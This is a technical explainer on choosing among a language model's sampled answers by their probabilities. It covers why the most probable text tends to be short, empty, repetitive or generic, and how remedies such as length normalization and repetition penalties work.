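# Choosing among sampled answers by likelihood or self-certainty: biases toward short, repetitive and generic text

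## How a model's own probabilities are used to choose among its answers

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better output from a language model without retraining it. A program samples n answers to one prompt, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring answer. The best-known version uses a second model, trained to judge answers, to produce the scores. A version that needs less compute bases the scores on the probabilities the first model computed while writing the answers. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes such scores as increasingly common proxies for the quality of a model's reasoning. However, a model's most probable text can be short, repetitive or bland, and a rule that rewards probability may return it instead of a correct answer.

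### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary size between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand tokens. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything written so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives the next-token distribution, a set of positive probabilities that add up to one.

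To write an answer, the program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so one prompt can yield many different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues introduced Google's chatbot Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). They observed that low temperatures favor common words, which are safe but unspecific, while high temperatures bring in rarer words, such as names, at a greater risk of error.

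The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it. The end marker counts as one more factor. Since no factor exceeds one, the product can only shrink as an answer gets longer, and for a few hundred tokens it is too small to handle comfortably. Programs therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying. For an answer y of m tokens to a prompt x, the total log-probability is

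$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the i-th. Dividing the sum by m gives the average log-probability. Perplexity, the usual yardstick for language models, is e raised to the power of minus that average:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{m}\log p(y\mid x)\Big).$$

Some invented numbers show how the three measures relate. Candidates A and B have three tokens each, and candidate C has six.

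| Candidate | Token probabilities | Product | Total log-probability | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.360 | −1.02 | −0.34 | 1.41 |
| B | 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.252 | −1.38 | −0.46 | 1.58 |
| C | 0.8, six times | 0.262 | −1.34 | −0.22 | 1.25 |

A has a higher average log-probability than B and a lower perplexity. Perplexity always falls when the average rises, so choosing the highest average and choosing the lowest perplexity return the same candidate, whatever the lengths. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, therefore test only one of the two. Total log-probability agrees with the average on A and B, which are equally long, but when C is included, the total ranks A first and the average ranks C first.

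None of these measures tests whether an answer is true. According to Aboulalaâ, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of a large corpus as probable as possible, and the objective contains no term for whether a statement is correct. A high probability therefore means that an answer is typical of the text the model learned from. The case for selecting by probability is that typical answers to well-covered questions are often right.

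### Best-of-n with a reward model and without one

A reward model is a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to express how good the answer is. Developers usually train it on human judgments about which of two answers is better; for mathematics they may train it on solutions already marked right or wrong. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the procedure in its standard form:

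1. Draw n candidates independently from the language model, all for the same prompt x.
2. Pass each candidate $y_k$ to the reward model and record its score $r(x, y_k)$.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score and discard the others.

Choosing among sampled answers works only if at least one candidate is good and the selector, the rule that scores the candidates and returns one, picks a good one. Drawing more samples directly helps only with the first condition. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that, across several domains where a program can check the answer, the share of problems with at least one correct sample grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. Whether that growth improves accuracy depends on the selector.

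The version without a reward model changes only the second step. As the model writes each candidate, the program stores the log-probability of every token the model picks. It then sums or averages these numbers and uses the result in place of $r(x, y_k)$. Other scores use more of the next-token distribution than the chosen token's probability. The best known is self-certainty, which Kang and colleagues proposed.

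One reason to score answers with the model's own probabilities is that this adds almost no computation, since the model already calculates them while generating the answer. By contrast, Kang and colleagues point out that an effective reward model often needs about as many parameters as the model it judges, must be trained, and gives unreliable scores to answers unlike those in its training data.

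Majority voting, which researchers often call self-consistency, is an alternative that takes little computation. The program extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. This works well for sums and multiple-choice questions, but not for programs or essays, because no two candidates are alike and each gets one vote. Even short answers cause trouble if their wording varies. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) notes that a vote counts two phrasings of one answer as separate answers. A probability score avoids these problems because it gives every candidate a number, whether or not it resembles the others.

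In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) tested whether total log-probability picks out good answers. They used seven models, including four from Microsoft's small Phi series and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. For each question they sampled up to 50 candidates at temperature 1 and returned the most probable. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and question set. Greedy decoding, which generates one answer instead of 50, was harder to beat, and every model gained over it on at least one set, but not on all. Average log-probability and majority vote generally gave larger gains than total log-probability. For most questions at least one of the 50 candidates was correct, so a better selection method could still improve the results considerably.

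Huang and colleagues also found that correct answers tend to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination they examined. That comparison pools answers to different questions, though, while a selector compares answers to the same question. If a model gives high-probability, correct answers to easy questions and low-probability, wrong answers to hard ones, the pooled data will show a strong link between probability and correctness even when probability doesn't help choose among the answers to any given question.

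*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested separately whether probability predicts correctness across different questions and among repeated answers to the same question. The tests used open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, with up to about eight billion parameters, on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, code and instruction-following. Across different questions in one benchmark, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct, most clearly in mathematics. Among repeated answers to the same question, there was no consistent relation. The correlations were often weak, and some were positive and others negative, though they were larger where the model answered more of its attempts correctly. The score therefore seems to be most useful where the model already does well, which limits its value for improving answers. The gains in the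 earlier experiment are real, but they don't show that probability reliably identifies the correct answers to a single prompt.

### Searching for probable text and picking it from a sample

A program can also search for probable text, and the literature on the faults of probable text relies heavily on such searches. The standard method is beam search. As *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes it, the program keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers. At each step it extends every one of them with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results, and keeps only the best few. Beam search with only one unfinished answer is greedy decoding. Keeping several lets the program find a probable answer that starts with a less probable token.

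The goal of the search is to find the mode, the single most probable sequence under the model. Huang and colleagues show that finding it exactly is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method keeps the computation manageable as answers get longer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, however, so best-of-n samples a set of answers and only has to evaluate those.

Best-of-n and beam search head for the same place. Zenn and Geiping note that a wide enough beam returns the mode, and so does picking the most probable of n samples as n grows without limit. At ordinary settings they can land far apart. Adiwardana and colleagues gave Meena the question "Why do you like the ocean?" and printed ten outputs from each method. Beam search returned near-copies of one another, most of them variants of a sentence in which the speaker doesn't like the ocean but loves it. The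 sampled answers mentioned snorkeling, Hawaii and a degree in marine biology. Every one of the ten beam outputs had a higher score than every sampled one. (The paper labels the scores as log-probability per token, but values near −13 are implausibly low for that, so only the ordering is safe to use.)

The difference is that best-of-n can return only what the model has actually sampled. A dreadful answer that the model almost never writes will almost never be among the candidates, however high its score. This protection wears off as n rises. Suppose that a certain kind of flawed answer makes up a fraction q of the model's samples, and that whenever one is present it gets the top score. Best-of-n then returns a flawed answer with probability

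$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

If 2% of samples have a flaw, the chance that at least one sample has it is 2% with one sample, 15% with eight and 73% with 64. A scoring fault that favors flawed samples can therefore go unnoticed at n = 4 but affect most of the selected answers at n = 64.

In experiments, choosing the most probable answer from a larger set of samples often stops helping and sometimes makes results worse. For Meena, choosing the most probable of 20 samples beat using a single sample by about ten percentage points on the average of the share of replies that human raters judged sensible and the share they judged specific. With 400 samples, the replies were less sensible than with 20. In tests by Huang and colleagues, most gains levelled off at 10 or 20 candidates, and in some cases accuracy then fell. They attributed part of the decline to weak models whose probabilities carried little information,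 and part to the selection of short answers that skipped the written-out reasoning. Kang and colleagues tested a Llama model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that selection by perplexity stopped improving or got worse beyond 16 candidates.

### How far selection can move the output

There is a limit to how much best-of-n can change what a model produces, and it doesn't depend on the score. The usual way to express it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that a single sample is the answer y, and π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) for the probability that best-of-n returns y. The divergence is the average of log(π⁽ⁿ⁾(y)/π(y)) over the answers that best-of-n returns. It is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Beirami and colleagues proved that

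$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi\big)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula can be derived by giving each possible answer a rank u, the share of the model's samples that score below it. A single sample's rank is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has rank u with density $n u^{n-1}$, because the other n − 1 must all fall below it. The average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n.

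The derivation assumes that ties never happen and that no single answer makes up a noticeable share of the samples. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is not always an equality, although earlier papers had used it as one. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which gives a divergence of log 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula's value keeps growing with n. The formula is close to the true value for long answers, where the model rarely writes the same text twice.

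At n = 64 the bound is 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.17 nats. Since e^3.17 is about 24, an answer returned by best-of-64 is, on a geometric average, at most about 24 times as likely as it would be from one sample. A cruder bound applies to each answer separately. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that no rule that returns one of n samples can make any answer more than n times as likely, because the answer has to appear in one of the n draws. This holds whether the rule uses a reward model, a probability score, a vote or a coin toss.

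If the model writes an empty answer once in a billion samples, choosing among n = 64 samples therefore returns it less than once in fifteen million times. Beam search has no such limit and may return it every time. The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction, and the flaw's increase from 2% of the output to 73% is well within it.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how sampling more answers and keeping the one that an imperfect reward model scores highest can lower the quality of the output, an effect researchers call reward hacking. The reward model overrates some answers, and having more candidates makes it more likely that an overrated one is selected, even if no model is trying to cheat.

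A selector that uses the model's own probabilities has no reward model to exploit, but it still picks the answer with the highest score, and that score is a proxy for quality that can be high for other reasons. The open questions are what those reasons are, how much they reduce the quality of the chosen answers in practice, and whether they resemble the known biases of reward models.

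## Why the most probable text is often generic or repetitive

Researchers in machine translation and image captioning have long known that searching harder for probable text can make the output worse. In open-ended writing, where a prompt has many acceptable continuations, Holtzman and colleagues found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that the most probable text is extremely repetitive. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), measured how quality changes across the whole range of probabilities, not just at the very top.

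### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. Each prompt was the first 20 words of an existing text, and each continuation was 30 tokens long. They picked 100 continuations with widely different log-probabilities and had 146 crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with total log-probability up to −58.09 and fell above that value, a pattern called the likelihood trap.

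In their examples, text much less probable than the peak is gibberish, and text much more probable is repetitive. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a sensible continuation about one of the players had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon began copying the prompt had −14. For a prompt about a company's phone menu, a string of broken names had −229, a reasonable continuation −86, and a copy of the prompt −23.

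Length can't explain this result, because every continuation had 30 tokens. Dividing by length would not move the trap, which is at an average log-likelihood of −1.94 per token, or a perplexity of about 7.

The position of the peak is reported to two decimals but is much less certain than that. The published curve has only 20 points, each the average rating of five sentences. The raters also disagreed a good deal. In a separate check, five people judged each set of continuations, and their agreement on which of two was better was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The 100 sentences also continue different prompts, which is a bigger problem for anyone building a selector. When Zhang and colleagues looked at prompts separately, a cutoff at −58.09 removed almost no samples for some of them and nearly half for others. Many prompts probably have a trap, but the likelihood at which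 it starts varies from prompt to prompt.

Across all prompts, less than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples lay past the peak, so a person who read a few samples would rarely see one. But best-of-n selection by log-probability returns a sample from past the peak whenever the n samples include one, because such a sample has a higher log-probability than every sample before the peak. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.995⁶⁴, or about 27%, with 64 samples and above 99% with 1,000.

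### How a good model can have a bad mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model could give bad text a higher probability than any single good answer. (MAP, short for maximum a posteriori, means returning the most probable output.) Good answers to an open question can differ in countless details, so each exact wording gets only a tiny share of the probability, while an empty reply has only one form and its probability isn't divided.

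Yoshida and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a sentence has 20 equally likely correct translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs instead. A model that learns these frequencies exactly gives each correct translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10. The mode, or most probable output, is a correct translation as long as ε is below one third, which is a lot of noise. In the second example, the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and 2¹⁰⁰ versions are acceptable. With ten bad outputs again, the threshold falls to about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If even one training example in a trillion is bad, the mode is a bad output, although sampling from the model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion tries. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so they call these bad outputs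 low-entropy distractors because their probability is concentrated on a few outputs.

Suppose a model returns an empty answer with probability 0.001, and 10,000 good answers share the remaining 0.999 equally. Each good answer has a probability of 0.0000999, so the empty answer is about ten times as likely as any one of them. Best-of-n selection by total log-probability therefore picks the empty answer whenever it is among the candidates.

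| Method | Chance of returning the empty answer |
|---|---|
| One sample | 0.1% |
| Most probable of 64 samples | 6.2% |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 63% |
| Exact search for the mode | 100% |

This model gives a good answer 999 times in 1,000, so the selection rule causes nearly all of the failures in the lower rows. The example exaggerates by treating good answers as equally likely. When a real question has one standard answer, that answer can easily be more probable than the empty one.

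A distractor matters in best-of-64 only if it is common enough to be sampled, such as a stock reply or a copy of the question. The trillion-to-one distractor from the abstract-writing case is too rare. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "I don't know", a common and reasonable remark that makes a chatbot useless if it says it on every turn. The phrase has few variants, while the informative replies divide their probability among thousands of wordings. So it can be the most probable reply even if the model would nearly always say something more specific.

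Yoshida and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which choosing probable text removes errors. Their example is a perfect model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, but the most probable story has none, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. (They give the chance of sampling a story without errors as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance of an error in every word. The chance of no errors is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.) As likelihood rises, errors that can take many forms become rarer, while errors that take few forms become more common. Together these effects would produce a curve like the one Zhang and colleagues found, with quality rising at first and then falling.

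Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the mode, or most probable response, for each of 1,000 instructions. For Meta's LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the mode was empty for 70.7% of them. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions with full responses. Non-empty modes were sometimes bad too. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, Guanaco's were often a piece of it, and 46 of Alpaca's were a placeholder for missing output.

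The pattern of failures supports Yoshida and colleagues' explanation. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly answered factual questions with a single correct answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes mainly on open-ended requests. Empty modes were also more common when the reference answer was longer, even though the probability of an empty answer fell or hardly changed. This would be expected if the good answers became more numerous and each one less probable. The argument shows only that a model can have a bad mode without being faulty, and Yoshida and colleagues don't claim that current models are free of faults.

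### Typical text and the most probable text

Information theory gives a more general reason, which applies even when the training data contain no noise at all. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. Entropy, in its exact definition, is the average surprisal of a token drawn from the distribution:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v).$$

In a long sampled text, some tokens are more probable than expected and others less, and these differences roughly cancel. The text's total log-probability is therefore close to minus the sum of the entropies at each step. Information theorists call such texts typical. The mode, which is the single most probable text, has a much higher log-probability, and a long random sample almost never comes near it.

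A biased coin shows how the most probable sequence can be atypical. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences and only one with all heads, so real tosses usually give close to 60 heads. If someone samples 64 sequences of 100 tosses and keeps the most probable, it will usually have about 71 heads. Best-of-n selection by likelihood thus moves the output away from typical sequences and toward the mode, but stops well short of it.

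Human writing also mixes probable and improbable choices. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how five open language models ranked each token in fiction, news and encyclopedia articles written by people. The median rank was 1 or 2, so writers often used one of the model's two most probable tokens. But the mean rank was between 50 and 155. About 18% of the tokens were outside the model's top ten, and about 8% were outside its top 50.

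The improbable choices were mostly informative words. In a separate analysis with three sizes of GPT-2, 42% of tokens from content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers) fell outside the model's ten most probable tokens, compared with 12% of tokens from function words such as "the" and "of". A score that adds up log-probabilities therefore tends to penalize a text most for the words that make it specific, and a bland text avoids much of that penalty.

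Aiming for typical text doesn't necessarily produce good text. Locally typical sampling draws tokens whose surprisal is close to the entropy, or average surprisal, at that step. Garcés Arias and colleagues compared it with nucleus sampling, a standard method that draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a set value, such as 0.9. At comparable settings, each method ruled out 8.8% of the tokens that human writers had used. A stricter setting of locally typical sampling ruled out 55%, because the unexpected words people choose are often more surprising than the average. The theory explains why the most probable text is unlike ordinary writing, but it doesn't provide a score for picking the best candidate.

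### How repetition feeds itself

Loops have an additional cause. Each time a passage repeats, the model gives the next repetition a higher probability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this with a model of 750 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They copied each one many times in a row, fed the copies to the model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. Their results suggest that a loop forms in these steps:

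1. The program writes a sentence. If it always picks the most probable token, the sentence will have a high probability.
2. The next sentence happens to start the same way. The model now gives a higher probability to the words that followed last time: after "I love oranges. I love", the word "oranges" is likelier than after "I love" alone. In the experiment, one earlier copy was enough to raise the probability of more than 90% of tokens, even in the random strings.
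3. Each further copy raises the probabilities again, until they level off near a ceiling.
4. Once every token of the sentence is the most probable next token, greedy decoding can only go on repeating it.

With repetition, a sentence's probability rose faster and levelled off higher if the sentence was more probable to begin with. Text chosen for its probability is therefore especially likely to loop.

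An invented example shows how much repetition can raise a text's probability. Suppose each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.3 the first time, 0.6 in the second copy, 0.9 in the third and 0.95 after that. Five copies have log-probabilities of −12.0, −5.1, −1.1, −0.5 and −0.5, which add up to −19.2. Five different sentences of the same length, with every token at 0.3, add up to −60.2, so the repetitive text is much more probable. Averaging over tokens doesn't remove this advantage, because every nearly certain token raises the average.

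With greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences and 14.5% of the sentences in the output of Xu and colleagues' model were duplicates, compared with 1.1% and 0.01% in human text. With nucleus sampling, only 1.4% of the same model's four-word sequences were duplicates. Random sampling is less likely to start a loop, and sooner or later it will produce a word that breaks one. This helps best-of-n because most candidates won't contain a loop, but any candidate that does has a large advantage when the candidates are compared.

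### Rival explanations of the loops

Researchers disagree about why models learn to repeat themselves. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, list several explanations and note that every remedy based on them reduces repetition. A remedy's success is therefore weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

One theory is that the problem comes from the training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the next token correctly and never evaluates a whole text. Zhang and colleagues make the related criticism that training penalizes a model heavily for giving real text a low probability, but does much less to stop it from giving bad text a high one. In 2019, Welleck and colleagues responded with unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for giving high probability to tokens that have already appeared. In tests by Xu and colleagues, this cut duplicate four-word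 sequences under greedy decoding from 44% to 28%, and a version that also penalized repetition in whole generated sequences cut them to 7.6%. However, the second version's continuations usually had little to do with the prompt. In both versions, the probability of a repeated sentence still rose with each copy, so the training made loops rarer but did not remove the mechanism that produces them.

Li and colleagues instead emphasize repetition in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five collections by how often pairs of adjacent words recurred, split each collection into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output had over ten times as much repetition as the training text. They then trained models on complete collections while randomly hiding repeated phrases, so that the models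 couldn't rely on them to predict later words. On Wikipedia text, this reduced the share of word pairs in the output that were repeats from 47% to 10%, compared with 3.6% in human writing. Hiding words at random, whether or not they were repeats, only reduced it to 38%.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed the suspected cause and left the text collection the same. But the treatment also made the model worse at predicting real text, with perplexity rising from 22 to 28. Good writing also repeats words, and that repetition is useful for prediction. An article about a city, for example, will mention its name many times. Preventing the model from using this information reduces loops but also keeps it from learning something it should.

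A third explanation is that a model is trained on human text but generates by continuing its own output, and once that output contains an odd repetition, the context no longer resembles anything in the training data. The Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used almost never has the same sentence twice in a row (0.02%), so a model trained on it has hardly any examples of how such a passage should continue. An earlier study by He and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues discuss, counts against the strong form of this view. It found that a model could start from repetitive model-generated text and still recover and produce good text, provided that the program sampled tokens instead of always taking the most probable one.

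These explanations are compatible. Copying helps a model predict real documents, and the model learns to copy more when its training data contain more repetition. The data contain few examples of when to stop. Greedy decoding then follows the copied words wherever they are most probable. It's less clear whether the high probabilities are mistakes. If a text has already repeated a sentence five times, it may well be a song lyric or spam, and a sixth copy really is likely. Even a perfect model would then give a loop a high probability once it had started, and the loop would be another low-entropy distractor like the empty answer. Model error may make loops worse, but none of these experiments shows how often a perfect model would loop.

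### Larger, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Much of this evidence comes from models that are small and old by current standards. When Li and colleagues tested Meta's OPT models with greedy decoding, repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters. Further increases in size helped less, and the 66-billion-parameter version still repeated itself a lot.

Fine-tuning on instructions can help more, but the content of the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than the instruction format. Without fine-tuning, 48% of the word pairs in LLaMA2-7B's output were repeats. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on Alpaca's instructions and responses, which contain little repetition, the figure was 15%. When they instead fine-tuned the model only on instruction data they wrote from Wikipedia text, which is more repetitive, the figure was 54%.

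Recent models can still loop badly, even with sampling. In *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, continue 1,314 Wikipedia passages using nine sampling methods. Between 79% and 86% of the token pairs in its output were repeats. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B repeated far fewer on the same task, 17% to 36% with the three methods they tried. These results suggest that loops are not caused by greedy decoding and beam search alone, and that newer models may still produce them. Sampling also protects best-of-n less when most candidates contain loops, because the selector has few clean ones to choose from.

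Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which gives them more room to get stuck repeating themselves. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested them on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), every reasoning model looped on some problems. Within a model family, larger versions looped less. In the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families, reasoning models looped heavily while the instruction-tuned versions barely looped, even when ten repeats were enough to count. This is partly why developers advise against running reasoning models at low temperature. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) gives the usual recommendation as 0.6 to 1. Best-of-n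 candidates are normally sampled at temperatures in that range, so they should loop less often than the greedy results suggest.

Human readers still rate highly probable text poorly. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B to continue 50 prompts from Wikipedia and news articles with five generation methods. Readers scored these and the original human continuations from 1 to 5. *The Truncation Blind Spot* reports average scores of 2.00 for beam search, 2.30 for contrastive search (which chooses among the top tokens but penalizes repetition) and 3.26 for the human text. The sample was small, and the readers were two of the paper's authors, although they didn't know which method had produced which text. Even so, the gap between beam search and human text is large, and it agrees with what Zhang and colleagues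 found for GPT-2.

A simple test for exact repetition would miss some of these loops. In an example from *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Llama-3.1 continued an officer's biography using beam search. In the continuation, he commands the first battalion of a regiment one year, the second the next year, then the third and the fourth. The numbers change, so no sentence exactly copies another, but the text no longer adds anything new.

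These results don't show that the largest current models loop when they answer ordinary questions. The tests used open models, mostly with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and many asked the model to continue an article, which has many acceptable continuations. Mathematics problems and factual questions have fewer good answers, so by Yoshida and colleagues' argument a distractor is less likely to be the most probable output. But the AIME results show that a long chain of reasoning can loop even when the final answer is a single number.

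### Remedies and their limits

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the likelihood trap by discarding samples that are too probable. Their method, selective sampling, draws complete texts from the model and rejects any whose log-probability is above a cutoff, which they set at the measured peak. It then keeps each remaining text with a probability that increases with its likelihood. This was meant to favor probable text while avoiding the worst of it, but raters consistently preferred the output of the ordinary methods, including nucleus sampling and plain temperature sampling.

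Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they used the same cutoff for every prompt, although for some prompts it removed nearly half the samples and left only the worse ones. Second, total log-probability doesn't capture something that readers notice. To test this, they paired texts generated at temperature 0.7 with ordinary samples that had the same total log-probability. Raters preferred the low-temperature texts. Low temperature makes unlikely words rarer at each step, whereas an ordinary sample can reach the same total with one bizarre word and many nearly certain ones. So even with a perfectly placed cutoff, a selector that uses total log-probability would score these texts as equal.

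Yoshida and colleagues propose restricting the search to answers that don't have a known fault and then taking the most probable of those. If A(y) is some property of an answer, such as its length, the search looks for

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\;p\big(y\mid x,\;A(y)=a\big).$$

They tested this with exact searches on a translation model and a story-writing model, fixing the answer's length at values up to 12 tokens. Once the required length was enough for a full sentence, the most probable answer was almost always fluent and relevant. Excluding the empty answer did not reveal another kind of degenerate text. For LLaMA-7B, exact search required too much computation, and a length requirement wouldn't have removed the copied prompts. They instead used a beam search guided by a classifier, which found answers that were more probable than those from ordinary beam search and that human raters judged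 to be better.

This is easy to adapt to best-of-n. A program can drop candidates that are empty, stuck in a loop or copied from the prompt, then compare the probabilities of the rest. But someone has to think of each fault in advance and write a test for it. A length check won't catch a copy of the prompt that is as long as a real answer, a check for exact repeats would miss the officer and his battalions, and a dull but grammatical reply passes all of these tests.

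Another approach is to change the model's probabilities through training. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences and taught it to lower the probability of each new copy. Under greedy decoding, the method, called DITTO, cut the share of duplicate four-word sequences from 44% to 22%, which is still 20 times the rate in human text. It did not make the model worse at predicting real text, and people preferred the fine-tuned model's output to the original's in 84% of comparisons.

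Ding and colleagues' method needs no training and also deals with generic words. At each step, it changes the logit z of token i to

$$\tilde z_i=z_i+\alpha\big[(z_i-z_i^{\text{prior}})-c_i\,\sigma\big].$$

Here $z_i^{\text{prior}}$ is the token's logit when the model is given no context. Subtracting it lowers the scores of words that are common everywhere and raises the scores of words that the context makes more likely. $c_i$ is the number of times the token occurred in the last 128 tokens, and σ is the standard deviation of the logits, which makes the penalty larger when the model is more confident. α controls the strength of the whole correction.

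With nucleus sampling, this correction reduced repeated token pairs in Qwen3-8B's output from 81% to 59%, and two language models acting as judges preferred the new text. The best value of α varies by task. Mathematics needs a weak correction because derivations have to repeat symbols, and a strong penalty could damage them.

A selector can use a similar idea to avoid generic replies. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2016 method by Jiwei Li and colleagues that ranks candidates partly by how well the original message can be guessed from the reply. "I don't know" fits almost any message, so it gives little clue to which one came before it and ranks low. The method needs an additional model trained to make that guess, so it loses much of the saving that makes selecting by the first model's own probabilities attractive.

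## Length normalization: from favoring short answers to favoring long ones

In the experiment that revealed the likelihood trap, every continuation had 30 tokens, but sampled answers to a real prompt can differ in length by a factor of ten or more. Total log-probability then strongly favors the shorter ones. The standard fix is length normalization, which rescales the total to make answers of different lengths comparable. Its simplest form, the average log-probability per token, removes most of this bias but can favor long answers, especially if they contain a lot of predictable text.

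### Why the total favors short answers

Each token adds a negative number to an answer's total log-probability, so longer answers tend to score lower regardless of quality. If the tokens of a typical answer have an average log-probability of −0.3, an answer with 100 more tokens scores 30 lower, which makes it about ten trillion times less probable.

The probabilities themselves may be perfectly accurate, as in Yoshida and colleagues' examples. The problem arises when a selector scores an answer by the probability of one exact wording.

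A short answer does lose some likelihood because the end marker is improbable where most texts would continue, but this loss can be small. Suppose a translation model gives the end marker a probability of one in 10,000 at the first step. The empty translation then has a log-probability of −9.2. A correct translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.7 drops below that once it reaches 26 tokens. For sentences at least that long, the empty translation therefore outscores the correct one, even though the model would generate it only once in 10,000 tries.

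Taking more samples makes such a bias stronger. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves that if a property becomes more common, or at least no less common, as the score rises, then selecting the highest-scoring of k independent samples makes it more common in the output, and the effect never shrinks as k grows. The paper applies this to unwanted behavior in models, but the proof works for any yes-or-no property, including "has fewer than 20 tokens".

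### The empty translation

The best-known evidence comes from machine translation, where a neural model also writes one token at a time, with the source sentence serving as the prompt. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences they tested.

To show this, they needed the true mode, which beam search isn't guaranteed to find. They combined beam search with an exhaustive depth-first search. A translation's total score can only fall as it grows, which is the same property that causes the bias, so once the program has one complete translation, it can discard every unfinished one that already scores lower. This is too slow for everyday translation but fast enough for analysis. Stahlberg and Byrne ran it on the entire English–German test set of WMT15, a 2015 translation competition,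 using a standard Transformer model.

Ordinary beam search missed the highest-scoring translation for most sentences, even when it kept 100 unfinished translations at a time. Those misses made the system usable, because the highest-scoring translation was often empty. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such a model needs "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they considered highly unsatisfactory. They also repeated the search with a minimum translation length and traced the empty outputs to a general bias toward shorter translations.

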